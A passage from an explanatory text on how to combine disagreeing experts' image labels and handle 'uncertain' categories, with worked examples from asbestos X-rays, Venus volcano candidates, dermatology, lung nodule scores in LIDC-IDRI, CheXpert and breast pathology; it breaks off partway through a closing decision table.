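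In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) applied this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three said "absent" for 1,513 of the men and "present" for 34. The model estimated that 5.4 percent of the men had the condition.

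| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of real cases missed | 24% | 36% | 25% |
| Estimated share of healthy men reported as cases | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance of a real case when only this reader says "present" | 27% | 6% | 27% |

The last row follows from the other estimates by Bayes' rule. A plain vote share would be 33 percent in all three situations.

The estimates of missed cases are very imprecise, though, because only about 91 of the men had the condition. The 36 percent for reader 2 has a standard error of 17 percentage points. A team that wants error tables for a rare feature needs many images, or a collection in which the feature is more common.

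The model also needs at least three experts. With two experts and two possible answers, it has five unknowns, but the ratings provide only three independent numbers. With three experts there are seven of each, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but not to check the model's assumptions. A fourth expert allows some checking, although Walter and Irwig warn that this may miss real problems.

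### When agreement misleads the method

The main assumption is that, for a given true answer, experts make mistakes independently of each other. The method has no access to the true answers, so it infers each expert's reliability from their agreement with the others. Two experts who share a habit can therefore make a better expert look unreliable.

Suppose the specialist is right 95 percent of the time and each of the two generalists 60 percent. Half the images contain the feature, and each person is as likely to miss it when it is present as to report it when it is absent. If the generalists make mistakes independently, they are both wrong on 16 images in 100 and agree on 52. Given enough images, the method correctly estimates all three people's accuracy.

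Now suppose the generalists trained together and are both wrong on 20 images in 100 instead of 16. Each is still right on 60, but they now agree with each other on 60. The method estimates that the specialist is right 70 percent of the time and the generalists 72 percent. When the specialist says "yes" and both generalists say "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.26, but the correct figure is 0.90.

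Collecting more images would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Walter and Irwig note that reader 2 appears to be the least accurate of their readers, but that readers 1 and 3 may simply share some mistakes. The best remedy is to include some images with an external check, such as a biopsy, and fix their labels at the known answers while estimating the error tables.

The method also assumes that an expert is equally reliable on every image of the same class. Some images are harder than others, so the method can give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. If six experts are each right 80 percent of the time and split four to two, the method puts the probability of the majority's answer at 0.94, assuming even prior odds. If thirty such experts split 20 to 10, it puts the odds at about a million to one in favour of the majority's answer. But thirty such experts should produce about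 six dissenters, so having ten suggests that the image is unusually hard and that the experts are less than 80 percent reliable on it.

These figures also show that the vote share estimates the proportion of experts who would say "present", while Dawid and Skene's method estimates the probability that "present" is true. If the team is asking for opinions, such as whether a picture is attractive, the method would treat experts with minority tastes as error-prone.

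### Volcanoes on Venus

In 1994, Smyth and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to the 269 possible volcanoes that their four geologists had marked. As far as they knew, nobody had used this kind of model on a large image collection before.

Their version has two layers, one for a candidate's type and one for whether a candidate of that type is a volcano. The geologists' five types had these probabilities of being a volcano: 0.98 (pit, paired echoes and slope), 0.80 (two of those three), 0.60 (flanks or a circular outline but no pit), 0.50 (a pit alone) and 0 (nothing volcano-like).

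Dawid and Skene's method handles the first layer by estimating the probability of each type from the four geologists' answers. The team then multiplied each of these by the type's probability of being a volcano and added the results. For one candidate, the method gave a probability of 0.536 to the second type, 0.452 to the third and 0.012 to the fourth. The probability of a volcano was therefore

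0.536 × 0.80 + 0.452 × 0.60 + 0.012 × 0.50 = 0.71

Such results often matched a majority vote or an average of the two more cautious geologists, whom the model had given more weight. But for several candidates, including this one, no simple vote or average would have produced the same figure. The team could also use the error tables to correct for the geologists' habits. For example, when one geologist chose the third type, the candidate most likely belonged to the second.

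Using the probabilities changed how well both the geologists and the software scored. The team first scored a volcano-finding program and the geologists against a list that two geologists had compiled together, counting every item on it as a volcano. It then scored them again using the probabilities, so that finding a candidate with a probability of 0.71 counted as 0.71 of a correct detection and 0.29 of a false alarm. In this second test, each geologist was scored against labels derived from the other three, so that no one's own labels affected their score. The new scores were "more realistic, if less flattering", and at low rates of false alarms the program's score fell more than the geologists' did.

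The new scores still depend on the geologists' opinions, so if geologists in general treat a summit pit as stronger evidence than it is, the model repeats their mistake.

### From ranked diagnoses to probabilities

Stutz and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal publication 2025) developed ways to combine dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They used 16,225 cases, each with up to three photographs, from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii, and set aside 1,939 of them for testing. The cases covered 419 conditions. At least three dermatologists with 5 to 30 years' experience had reviewed each case and given a confidence rating to every condition they listed. Because the ratings were not comparable between dermatologists, the researchers used them only to rank each dermatologist's conditions, treating equal ratings as ties.

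Earlier work on these cases combined the lists using inverse-rank weights. A dermatologist's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and tied conditions split the weight for their place. The method adds up the weights for each condition and divides by the total for all conditions. Stutz and colleagues call the resulting share the condition's plausibility.

The table applies this to the lesion that divided six dermatologists between hemangioma, the benign growth, and melanoma, the cancer.

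| Dermatologist's list, most likely first | Weight for hemangioma | Weight for melanoma | Weight for all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyogenic granuloma, then hemangioma, then melanoma | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| Angiokeratoma, then atypical mole | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Hemangioma, then a tie between mole, melanoma and bruising | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| A tie between hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
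| Melanoma only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hemangioma, then melanoma, then mole | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| Total | 2.83 | 2.33 | 8.67 |

Hemangioma, a benign growth, gets 2.83/8.67, or 33 percent, and melanoma, a cancer, gets 27 percent, so a single reference label would be "hemangioma". This result depends on how the weights are scaled. The dermatologist who was sure of melanoma contributes a total weight of 1, while those who listed three conditions in order contribute 1.83 each. If the team first scaled every dermatologist's weights to add up to 1, melanoma would lead by 32 percent to 30, and the same opinions would produce the label "melanoma".

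Inverse-rank weights also give only one set of plausibilities and don't show how much a different panel might have changed them. Stutz and colleagues therefore turned the plausibilities into a Dirichlet distribution, using them as vote shares and the reliability setting as the number of votes. Hemangioma ranks above melanoma about 60 percent of the time with a reliability of 10, and about 78 percent with a reliability of 100.

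There is no strong reason for a second choice to count exactly half as much as a first, so the researchers also used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats each dermatologist's ranked list as if it came from drawing conditions from a bag one at a time, without putting them back. The chance of drawing a condition is its plausibility divided by the total plausibility of all the conditions still in the bag.

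Suppose hemangioma has a plausibility of 0.5, melanoma 0.3 and everything else 0.2. The chance of drawing hemangioma first is 0.5. Melanoma then makes up 0.3 of the remaining 0.5, so the chance of drawing it second is 0.6. A list with hemangioma first and melanoma second has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The reverse order has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or 0.21. If a dermatologist ties the two for first place, the model adds the probabilities of both orders, which gives 0.51.

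The team has the lists and wants the plausibilities, so it runs the model backwards. A computer draws many sets of plausibilities, favouring those that would make the dermatologists' lists likely. The more the lists conflict, the more these sets vary. To represent more reliable dermatologists, the researchers entered each person's list up to ten times.

### Annotation certainty and adjusted accuracy

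Stutz and colleagues use these sets of plausibilities to measure how firmly the ratings support a single label. They find which condition ranks first most often, and define the annotation certainty as the proportion of sets in which it ranks first. If the reliability is 1 and the prior is uniform, the annotation certainty for the six experts who voted four to two is 0.77, the same as in the Beta calculation.

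Annotation certainty can be high even when an image is unclear. If a million experts split 51% to 49%, the certainty would be practically 1.

Researchers can also score a classifier with the same sets of plausibilities. The usual method compares the classifier's answer with the panel's single top label. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy compares the answer with the top label in each set and averages the results. A classifier that labels the four-to-two image "present" would score 0.77 instead of 1, and one that labels it "absent" would score 0.23 instead of 0.

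For the lesion that divided the dermatologists, the researchers compared two programs that each listed three conditions. One listed hemangioma, melanoma and an ordinary mole. The other listed hemangioma and two kinds of mole, but not melanoma. Under the usual method both would get full marks, because both listed hemangioma. The adjusted score for the program that included melanoma was 1.00 with the Plackett-Luce model and 0.99 with inverse-rank weights, while the program that left it out scored 0.70 and 0.52 respectively.

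Stutz and colleagues then scored four classifiers on all the test cases, with 1,000 sets of plausibilities for each case. At a medium reliability, at least a quarter of cases had an annotation certainty well below 1. An answer counted as right if the top label was among the classifier's first three conditions. By this measure, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets, which could easily change which of two similar classifiers looks better. The usual method typically overestimated performance and did not show this range.

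The classifiers did far worse when their first three conditions had to match the panel's first three, and a different classifier performed best. The second and third conditions matter because, as the researchers point out, irrelevant ones can confuse patients or make them anxious.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk raised annotation certainty on average, but many cases remained very uncertain. Researchers often report a program's accuracy on high-risk cases separately, but these results suggest it is not always clear which cases are high-risk.

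Two dermatologists also informally reviewed cases with very low certainty. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few cases to mistakes by the original dermatologists. So more ratings would probably not have settled most of these cases, although two people's informal impressions are limited evidence.

The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers chose the reliability instead of measuring it. They tried a range of values, and accuracy fell noticeably at the lower ones, so the figure of "at least a quarter" depends on what they considered medium reliability. Reporting results for several values is more honest than picking one, but a hospital can't tell from those results which value to believe. Comparing the panel's first choices with biopsies would help for conditions that a biopsy can confirm.

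The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that dermatologists compile their lists independently, so a habit that several of them share counts as several pieces of evidence. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, neither method gives more weight to better dermatologists. The two methods largely agreed on which cases were uncertain, with a correlation of 0.9, but could differ considerably on individual cases.

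Many studies still use only the panel's top label. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, which also uses 419 labels, counts a program as correct if the program's first three diagnoses include the panel's top one.

Missing individual ratings can also limit later comparisons. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to score AI models and individual dermatologists on the same cases, but could reconstruct the three dermatologists' separate lists of conditions from the public data for only 78 of 318 cases. The dermatologists had listed more conditions and been less confident on those 78 than on the other 240, so the comparison covers unusually difficult cases.

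### Testing the methods against a separate gold standard

To find out which method of combining ratings works best, researchers need the individual ratings and a better set of labels to compare the results with. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides both. Four pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience, separately marked cells and other objects in 446 microscope images and sorted them into 34 categories. A senior pathologist then reviewed all 14,579 annotations and produced a final list of 6,402 objects. Only 11 percent of the cells had been marked by all four pathologists, and 35 percent had been marked by just one.

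The researchers combined the four pathologists' categories in six ways and compared the results with the senior pathologist's.

| Method | Share of categories that matched |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.3% |
| LFC | 89.6% |
| Dawid and Skene | 89.3% |
| ZenCrowd | 88.3% |
| CATD | 85.7% |
| PM | 85.5% |

The four methods with unfamiliar names also estimate how reliable each rater or source is. None of them did better than a simple vote. Si and colleagues suggest that all four pathologists were so reliable that the more complex methods had little to correct.

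The number of categories may be another reason. With 34 categories, each pathologist's error table contains 34 × 33, or 1,122, error rates. That makes 4,488 for the four pathologists, with only about three annotations per error rate. Dawid and Skene's own data had a milder form of this problem. Five anaesthetists had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which required 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig note that such estimates are likely to be unstable unless the sample is very large.

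The gold standard may also favour the majority vote, because the senior pathologist worked from the four pathologists' annotations and may have been inclined to side with the majority when three chose one category and the fourth chose another. Labels from someone who had not seen the annotations would have been a fairer test, and biopsies, which Si and colleagues suggest for future versions, would be fairer still.

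The scores also cover only objects that a method had put in roughly the right place, so they don't measure how well the methods decide whether an object is there at all, which was where the pathologists disagreed most. And because the scores compare single labels, a method could score lower and still give better probabilities. The results do support trying a majority vote first when the experts on a panel have similar experience, and adopting a more complex method only if it does better on images with trustworthy labels.

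### When plain shares are enough

Plain shares work well when the team wants to know what people think and has no reason to trust some raters more than others. *A Bayesian Evaluation Framework for Subjectively Annotated Visual Recognition Tasks* (Prijatelj, McCurrie and colleagues, 2020) used them for judgements of facial beauty, apparent age, social attributes and ambiguous scenes. The aim was to predict how people respond to a picture, so correcting the raters' "errors" would have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The researchers also point out that a share is an average with no measure of its uncertainty.

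That uncertainty becomes small when there are enough ratings. Stutz and colleagues studied photographs that enthusiasts and experts had rated for beauty from 1 to 10, with an average of 222 ratings each. When they divided the photographs into "good" and "poor" at a score of 5, annotation certainty was high for most of the 10,000 they examined. With 222 votes, the measured share is typically off by only about 3 percentage points even when opinion is evenly split, compared with about 20 points with six votes.

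A small panel's shares can also be good enough for training a classifier, where random errors partly average out. They are riskier for judging a single image or a small test set, or when one expert is known to be much better than the rest.

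## Handling uncertain and intermediate categories

Many studies offer an intermediate category, such as "borderline", "indeterminate" or "cannot tell", for images that experts can't place in one of the main classes. Other studies create one afterwards from the images whose average ratings fall near the middle. Either way, the team has to drop these images, move them into a neighbouring class or keep them as a separate class. The best choice depends on which of four things the middle label means.

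### Four meanings of a middle label

Suppose four radiologists judge whether the heart on a chest X-ray is enlarged, and the team's file ends up with the entry "uncertain".

- The heart may be borderline. Everyone can see its edges, and it is slightly larger than usual. A sharper image would not help, but a written cut-off would.
- The image may not show enough. The heart is clearly enlarged or clearly normal, but a blur hides its edge. A second X-ray would probably settle the question.
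- The experts may be split. Two are sure that the heart is enlarged and two are sure that it is normal. None of them is uncertain, and the middle label comes only from combining their answers.
- None of the classes may fit. Fluid around a normal heart can make its outline look large, and neither "enlarged" nor "normal" describes that well. The team needs another class.

Only the blurred X-ray is clearly a case of inherent uncertainty. More ratings or a discussion might resolve the experts' disagreement, and experts may have no doubt about what the image of the borderline heart shows.

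Averaging can give the same score when experts are all unsure as when they are sure but disagree. On a scale from 1 (surely normal) to 5 (surely enlarged), ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and of 1, 1, 5, 5 both average 3. Eight combinations of four ratings have this average, including 2, 3, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5. The median of 1, 1, 5, 5 is also 3, because it is halfway between the two middle ratings.

The spread of the ratings distinguishes a split panel from one that agrees on the middle. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2, while four ratings of 3 have a standard deviation of 0. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone why four people all chose 3. They may have seen a borderline heart, a blurred one or something the scale did not cover.

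The rating form needs separate answers for "borderline", "the image does not show enough" and "none of these classes", each equally quick to give. It should not offer "the experts disagree", since no expert can know that while working alone. The team can identify disagreement later by comparing the individual ratings.

Asking unsure experts which way they lean also helps. For the test images in CheXpert, a large X-ray collection, radiologists chose between "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and "absent". Because this scale has no midpoint, researchers can later convert even a doubtful answer to a yes or a no without guessing which way the expert leaned. Experts who can see nothing useful still need a way to say so, because any lean they were forced to give would be arbitrary.

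### What a score of 3 means in LIDC-IDRI

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 lung CT scans that researchers have long used to train programs to assess nodules. Up to four radiologists scored how likely each nodule of 3 millimetres or more was to be cancer. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* lists the five scores: 1 is "highly unlikely", 2 "moderately unlikely", 3 "indeterminate likelihood", 4 "moderately suspicious" and 5 "highly suspicious".

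Even the wording for a rating of 3 has two meanings. One radiologist may use that rating for a nodule that looks about as likely to be cancer as not, and another for a nodule that is too small or faint to judge.

The project told the radiologists to assume that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. This made their scores easier to compare and limited the judgement to what the scan showed, but the scores are not estimates of the real patients' risk. In *Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Pulmonary Nodule Detection in CT Imaging*, however, Ypsilantis and Montana (2016) describe the scores as taking the patient's age and smoking history into account. A reader who relied on that description could mistake a score for an estimate of the actual patient's risk.

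The radiologists first worked alone, then saw one another's anonymous marks and could change their own, but they didn't have to agree. The collection therefore has several scores for many nodules and no official label. Researchers have to choose their own rule for turning the scores into a label, and the table applies six such rules to four invented nodules.

| Rule | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 5 |
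|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average below 3 is benign, above 3 malignant, exactly 3 dropped | dropped | dropped | malignant | benign |
| Average from 2.5 to 3.5 dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Median up to 2 is benign, from 4 malignant, the rest dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | benign |
| Average from 2.5 to 3.5 becomes a "medium" class | medium | medium | medium | medium |
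| Each score is a separate label, 3 dropped | no labels | 2 benign, 2 malignant | 1 malignant | 3 benign, 1 malignant |
| Each score is a separate label, 3 counts as benign | 4 benign | 2 benign, 2 malignant | 3 benign, 1 malignant | 3 benign, 1 malignant |

A nodule that four radiologists score 3, 3, 3 and 4 can be labelled malignant, "medium" or mostly benign, or be excluded, depending on the rule for combining the scores. The rule that labels it malignant does so because of one radiologist's extra point.

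Qin, Gu and colleagues (2021) used that first rule in *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels*. They counted 1,044 benign, 512 malignant and 949 uncertain nodules, and dropped the uncertain ones, which were 38 percent of the total. *MVCNet* (2021) applied the same rule to nodules that at least three radiologists had scored. It left out 405 uncertain nodules, the largest of the three groups, and kept 369 benign and 335 malignant ones.

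*Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) used the wider band from 2.5 to 3.5 and kept only the 809 nodules that all four radiologists had scored. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* describes a dataset that excludes both the 3s and the 2s ("moderately unlikely") as too doubtful. It compares 250 nodules that scored 1 with 270 that scored 4 or 5.

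Moving the 3s into a neighbouring class also has a large effect on the class balance. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy* (2018) counted scores of 1 to 3 as benign, which gave 3,212 benign labels and 1,040 malignant ones. In Qin and colleagues' count, 33 percent of the nodules are malignant if the uncertain ones are dropped. That share would be 20 percent if they were counted as benign and 58 percent if they were counted as malignant.

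Most of the uncertain nodules in Qin and colleagues' data probably got that label because the radiologists chose 3 or something close to it, rather than because they split between high and low scores. Only one radiologist had scored 284 of the 949 uncertain nodules, so those labels cannot reflect disagreement. Across the uncertain group, the scores of any two radiologists differed by 0.77 points on average, about the same as for benign nodules (0.78) and less than for malignant ones (1.05). Ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would give an average difference of 1.0, and ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 would give 2.67, so extreme splits must be a minority.

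Treating each score as a separate label avoids averaging but can give the same nodule contradictory labels. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, did this with 3,918 scores from 742 patients and dropped every 3. This removes a nodule that all four radiologists scored 3 but keeps one scored 1, 1, 5, 5 as four contradictory examples. Narayanan warns that dropping the 3s "should not be interpreted as improving clinical reliability", because doctors have to deal with indeterminate nodules in practice.

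### What a test without its hard cases measures

A program tested only on the remaining nodules has to separate those that radiologists found suspicious from those they did not, which can be much easier than it sounds. In Qin and colleagues' count, the benign nodules had an average diameter of 7.0 millimetres and the malignant ones 14.5. A program that only measured each nodule and called it malignant if it was more than 10 millimetres across would match the label for 965 of the 1,044 benign nodules and 369 of the 512 malignant ones, or 86 percent overall.

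The uncertain nodules averaged 7.5 millimetres, close to the average for benign ones, and 808 of the 949 were no more than 10 millimetres across. Classifying nodules by diameter alone would label almost all of these benign, and a test that left them out could not show whether this was a mistake.

A high score on the remaining nodules is therefore hard to interpret. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnose Like a Radiologist*, reported an accuracy of 95.36 percent after dropping 612 uncertain nodules and keeping 1,945. If every nodule had a known answer, and the program was right on 95.36 percent of the nodules kept but only half of those dropped, its accuracy on all 2,557 would be 84.5 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower than that, and can't be calculated from the published one.

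A hospital using the program can't leave out uncertain nodules as the study did, because it would first need several radiologists to score each one. A study that drops uncertain images should at least report how many there were and how the program classified them. If the program calls most of them malignant with high confidence, doctors need to know that, even if nobody can yet say which answers were wrong.

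*Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy* only partly excludes nodules with a middle median score. Its program compares each nodule with others and can use these harder cases for comparison, but its test score covers only the easier ones.

### Keeping the middle as a class

Ypsilantis and Montana kept the middle nodules and described each nodule's malignancy as low, medium or high. *Meta Ordinal Regression Forest for Medical Image Classification with Ordinal Labels* (2022) tested whether the middle group helps a program learn. Its method treats "benign", "unsure" and "malignant" as ordered categories, so confusing benign with malignant counts as a bigger mistake than confusing either with "unsure". Including the unsure nodules in training made the program better at separating benign from malignant nodules. The paper attributes this to the unsure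 nodules marking the boundary between the other two classes.

A middle class on an ordered scale makes sense if a 3 means "about as likely to be malignant as not". It is less suitable for a nodule that the scan barely shows, since a blurred image of an obvious cancer is not halfway between benign and malignant. "None of these" doesn't belong anywhere on the scale. If a team adds such answers to an ordered scale, the program learns to treat blurred images and unfamiliar objects as moderately suspicious.

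A third class, such as "unsure", also needs a use. In medical imaging, it could mean that the patient should have another scan in three months. If the hospital has no plan for these patients, somebody will still have to change the label to yes or no.

### Five ways to train on "uncertain"

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared five policies for handling uncertain labels in a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Software, not a panel, labelled the training images by matching phrases in the radiologists' written reports. It marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

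"Uncertain" here describes the wording of a report, which may or may not reflect a radiologist's doubt. The software gave this label to phrases such as "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema", but also to "heart size is stable". A radiologist who writes the second phrase may have no doubts, but it doesn't show whether the heart is enlarged, since a stable heart can be large or normal.

The software also made mistakes. Irvin and colleagues compared its output with the labels that two radiologists gave to 1,000 reports, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a program finds every uncertain label and adds no false ones. The software averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.94 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.29 for lung opacity.

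For some findings, the uncertain labels outnumber the positive ones. Pneumonia has 4,576 positive labels in the training set and 15,658 uncertain ones, so counting "uncertain" as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia cases.

The five policies were:

1. Ignore the uncertain label, but still learn from the X-ray's other labels.
2. Count it as absent.
3. Count it as present.
4. Train a first program without the uncertain labels, replace each of them with that program's own estimate of the probability, and train again.
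5. Treat "uncertain" as a third class during training, then compare only the probabilities of "present" and "absent" when testing.

The researchers tested the results on X-rays from 200 patients, which three radiologists had labelled by looking at the images. The table gives the area under the curve for each finding and policy.

| Finding | Share of training labels that are uncertain | Ignored | Absent | Present | Program's estimate | Third class |
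|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

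No policy was best for every finding. The difference between the best and worst policies was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly, which is not surprising with only 200 patients.

The researchers' explanations for the pattern reflect different meanings of "uncertain". They think radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean it is the most likely finding, so counting the label as present works well. For an enlarged heart, where the third class worked best, most uncertain labels came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement".

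Reports often contain the phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the software then marks both as uncertain. When radiologists reviewed the images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. In those cases, a policy that treats uncertain labels the same way for all 14 findings would get one of the two wrong.

These explanations came after the results, so another hospital should check them before copying the policies. Its radiologists may use "possible" more loosely. For each finding, a simple check is to have two or three experts look at perhaps 100 images labelled uncertain and count how many show the finding.

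### When "uncertain" decides the test

The choice has a more direct effect when a study uses such labels for testing, because it changes which answers count as correct. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, reported results both ways on a test set of 1,349 chest examinations. They also used software to extract labels from written reports.

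| Finding | Positive if "uncertain" counts as yes | Positive if "uncertain" counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 144 | 88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 133 | 99 |
| Edema | 45 | 20 |
| Pleural effusion | 66 | 60 |
| Consolidation | 36 | 30 |

Of the 45 edema cases, 25 are uncertain, compared with 6 of the 66 effusions. Suppose a program detects 18 of the 20 definite edema cases and 5 of the 25 uncertain ones. It has found 90 percent of the cases if only the definite ones count as edema, and 51 percent if the uncertain ones count too.

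In the study, the area under the curve hardly changed. Averaged over the five findings, the program with the highest value scored 0.787 when "uncertain" counted as yes and 0.791 when it counted as no. But its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that gives more weight to false alarms, fell from 0.261 to 0.216. Most of that fall may not mean that the program got worse, because random guessing scores about the same as the share of positive cases on this measure, and that share also fell, from 6.3 to 4.4 percent on average.

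Shahid and Iqbal treat the two rules as definitions of two different targets. A score under one rule is therefore not an upper or lower limit for the truth, and a study can't compare its score with another team's score under the other rule. Publishing both scores takes little extra work and lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

### A third class for disagreement

In 2019 the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the health researcher Gilbert Welch proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that disagreement be made a class. Riboldi (2020) reported in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that they wanted a diverse panel of pathologists to judge each tissue sample used for training. Programs would then learn to recognise three categories: samples that all the pathologists judge to be cancer, samples that all of them judge not to be cancer, and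 samples on which they disagree.

Adamson and Welch were concerned about overdiagnosis, which means finding abnormalities that fit the definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. Programs that detect ever smaller abnormalities will lead to more biopsies and more doubtful diagnoses. In a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they argued that doctors and patients could use the third category to consider less invasive treatment. They also wrote that patients whose diagnosis pathologists disagree about should be more optimistic than those whose cancer is obvious to everyone.

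Breast biopsies provide good evidence that such a grey area exists. Mercan, Mehta and colleagues, in *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, cite a study in which 115 American pathologists each judged 60 biopsies from a set of 240. Three specialists had first agreed on a diagnosis for every biopsy. The pathologists matched that diagnosis in 96 percent of their readings of invasive cancers, 87 percent of those of harmless tissue, and 84 percent of those of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. They matched it in only 48 percent of their readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but do not meet the definition of cancer. They chose a milder diagnosis in 35 percent of the atypia readings and a more serious one in 17 percent.

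These figures overstate the disagreement in everyday work because the researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies, supplied only one slide for each and gave the pathologists no common definitions. The specialists' diagnosis also isn't necessarily right, since nobody had shown that it predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' readings. Still, the gap between 96 and 48 percent is too large for the study's design alone to explain.

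The same figures can be used to argue against intermediate categories, because pathologists agreed least on atypia, which is already a named class between harmless and cancerous. A named middle class has a boundary on each side, so pathologists can err in either direction. Adamson and Welch's proposal avoids this problem because the third category is derived from the pathologists' votes, and none of them has to choose it.

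But that makes the category depend on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist has an independent 4 percent chance of calling an invasive cancer something else, in line with the figure above. Three pathologists would agree unanimously on 88 percent of these cancers. Twenty-nine pathologists, about the number who read each biopsy in the study, would agree unanimously on only 31 percent, and the other 69 percent would fall into the "disagreement" category. A team would have to fix the number of pathologists or replace unanimity with a threshold such as 90 percent agreement.

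Disagreement can also come from an oversight. One of the invasive cancers in the study was mostly confined to the ducts and had only a tiny area of invasion, which two of the three specialists missed at first but accepted once they met. Under the proposal, their first answers would have put this cancer in the grey area, and the patient might have been offered milder treatment as a result. Letting the pathologists discuss each disputed sample before it is placed in the grey area would remove some of these mistakes but would cost more.

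The central question is whether disputed cancers are less dangerous. Researchers could follow patients for years and compare those whose diagnosis was unanimous with those whose diagnosis was disputed. Treatment complicates this comparison, since a patient may do well after surgery either because the abnormality was harmless or because the operation worked. Unanimity also does not rule out overdiagnosis, because a whole panel can correctly apply the definition of cancer to something that would never have harmed the patient.

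Mercan and colleagues instead kept atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ as named classes. Their program first separated invasive cancer from everything else, then harmless tissue from the two intermediate classes, and finally those two from each other. At the last step, two versions of the program were right 83 and 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for 87 practising pathologists. This comparison gives the program an advantage, because it was trained and scored on labels from the same three specialists, while the pathologists had never seen how those specialists separated the two classes. The pathologists did better at the other two steps.

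### Mushrooms and Mars

Counting "uncertain" as present is like the table of mushroom characteristics described earlier, which counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is sensible when deciding what to eat. But when learning which features indicate poison, it mixes species known to be poisonous with species whose edibility is unknown, and a program that correctly recognised a harmless species could be scored as wrong.

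The compiler could have recorded "edible", "poisonous" and "unknown" and let users decide how cautious to be. A mushroom picker would then treat "unknown" as poisonous, while a researcher could exclude those mushrooms or investigate them. Similarly, a hospital may decide to refer every doubtful case, but if the dataset records all of them as diseased, nobody can later make a different decision.

Merging classes is another way to remove difficult intermediate categories. Högberg and colleagues describe a project in which researchers trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 percent of the time. The researchers then merged the types into 5 broader classes and trained a new program, which was right 92 percent of the time.

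The higher score does not mean that the new program is better at recognizing terrain. If 18 of the old program's 26 mistakes per 100 answers confused two types that the researchers later merged, the merger alone would have raised its score to 92 percent. Researchers can check this by converting the old program's answers to the broader classes and rescoring them.

Högberg and colleagues point out that the right set of classes depends on what the map is for. Mission planners choosing a landing site need to know which distinctions matter to a rover. If the 5 classes group firm ground with deep sand, the 92 percent figure is no use to them. But if the merged types are all equally safe to drive on, using 14 classes only adds errors that don't matter.

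### Choosing what to do

The table starts from the meaning of the middle label, since the same treatment can be right for one meaning and wrong for another.

| What the middle label means | How to recognise it | What to do with the label | What to do in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is borderline | Experts choose "borderline", or their scores cluster in the middle | Keep an ordered middle class. If the task needs a yes or a no, write down a cut-off and have the experts apply it. | Include these images and report the results on them separately. |
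| The image does not show enough | Experts choose "cannot tell" and name what is missing | Look for another image or an external check. Otherwise keep "cannot tell" outside the ordered scale. | Report how often the program gives a confident answer anyway. |
| The experts are split | Individual scores are far apart and few are in the middle | Look for an oversight or an unclear rule, and let the experts discuss the image. If the split remains, keep the reference distribution. | Report results with and without these images. |
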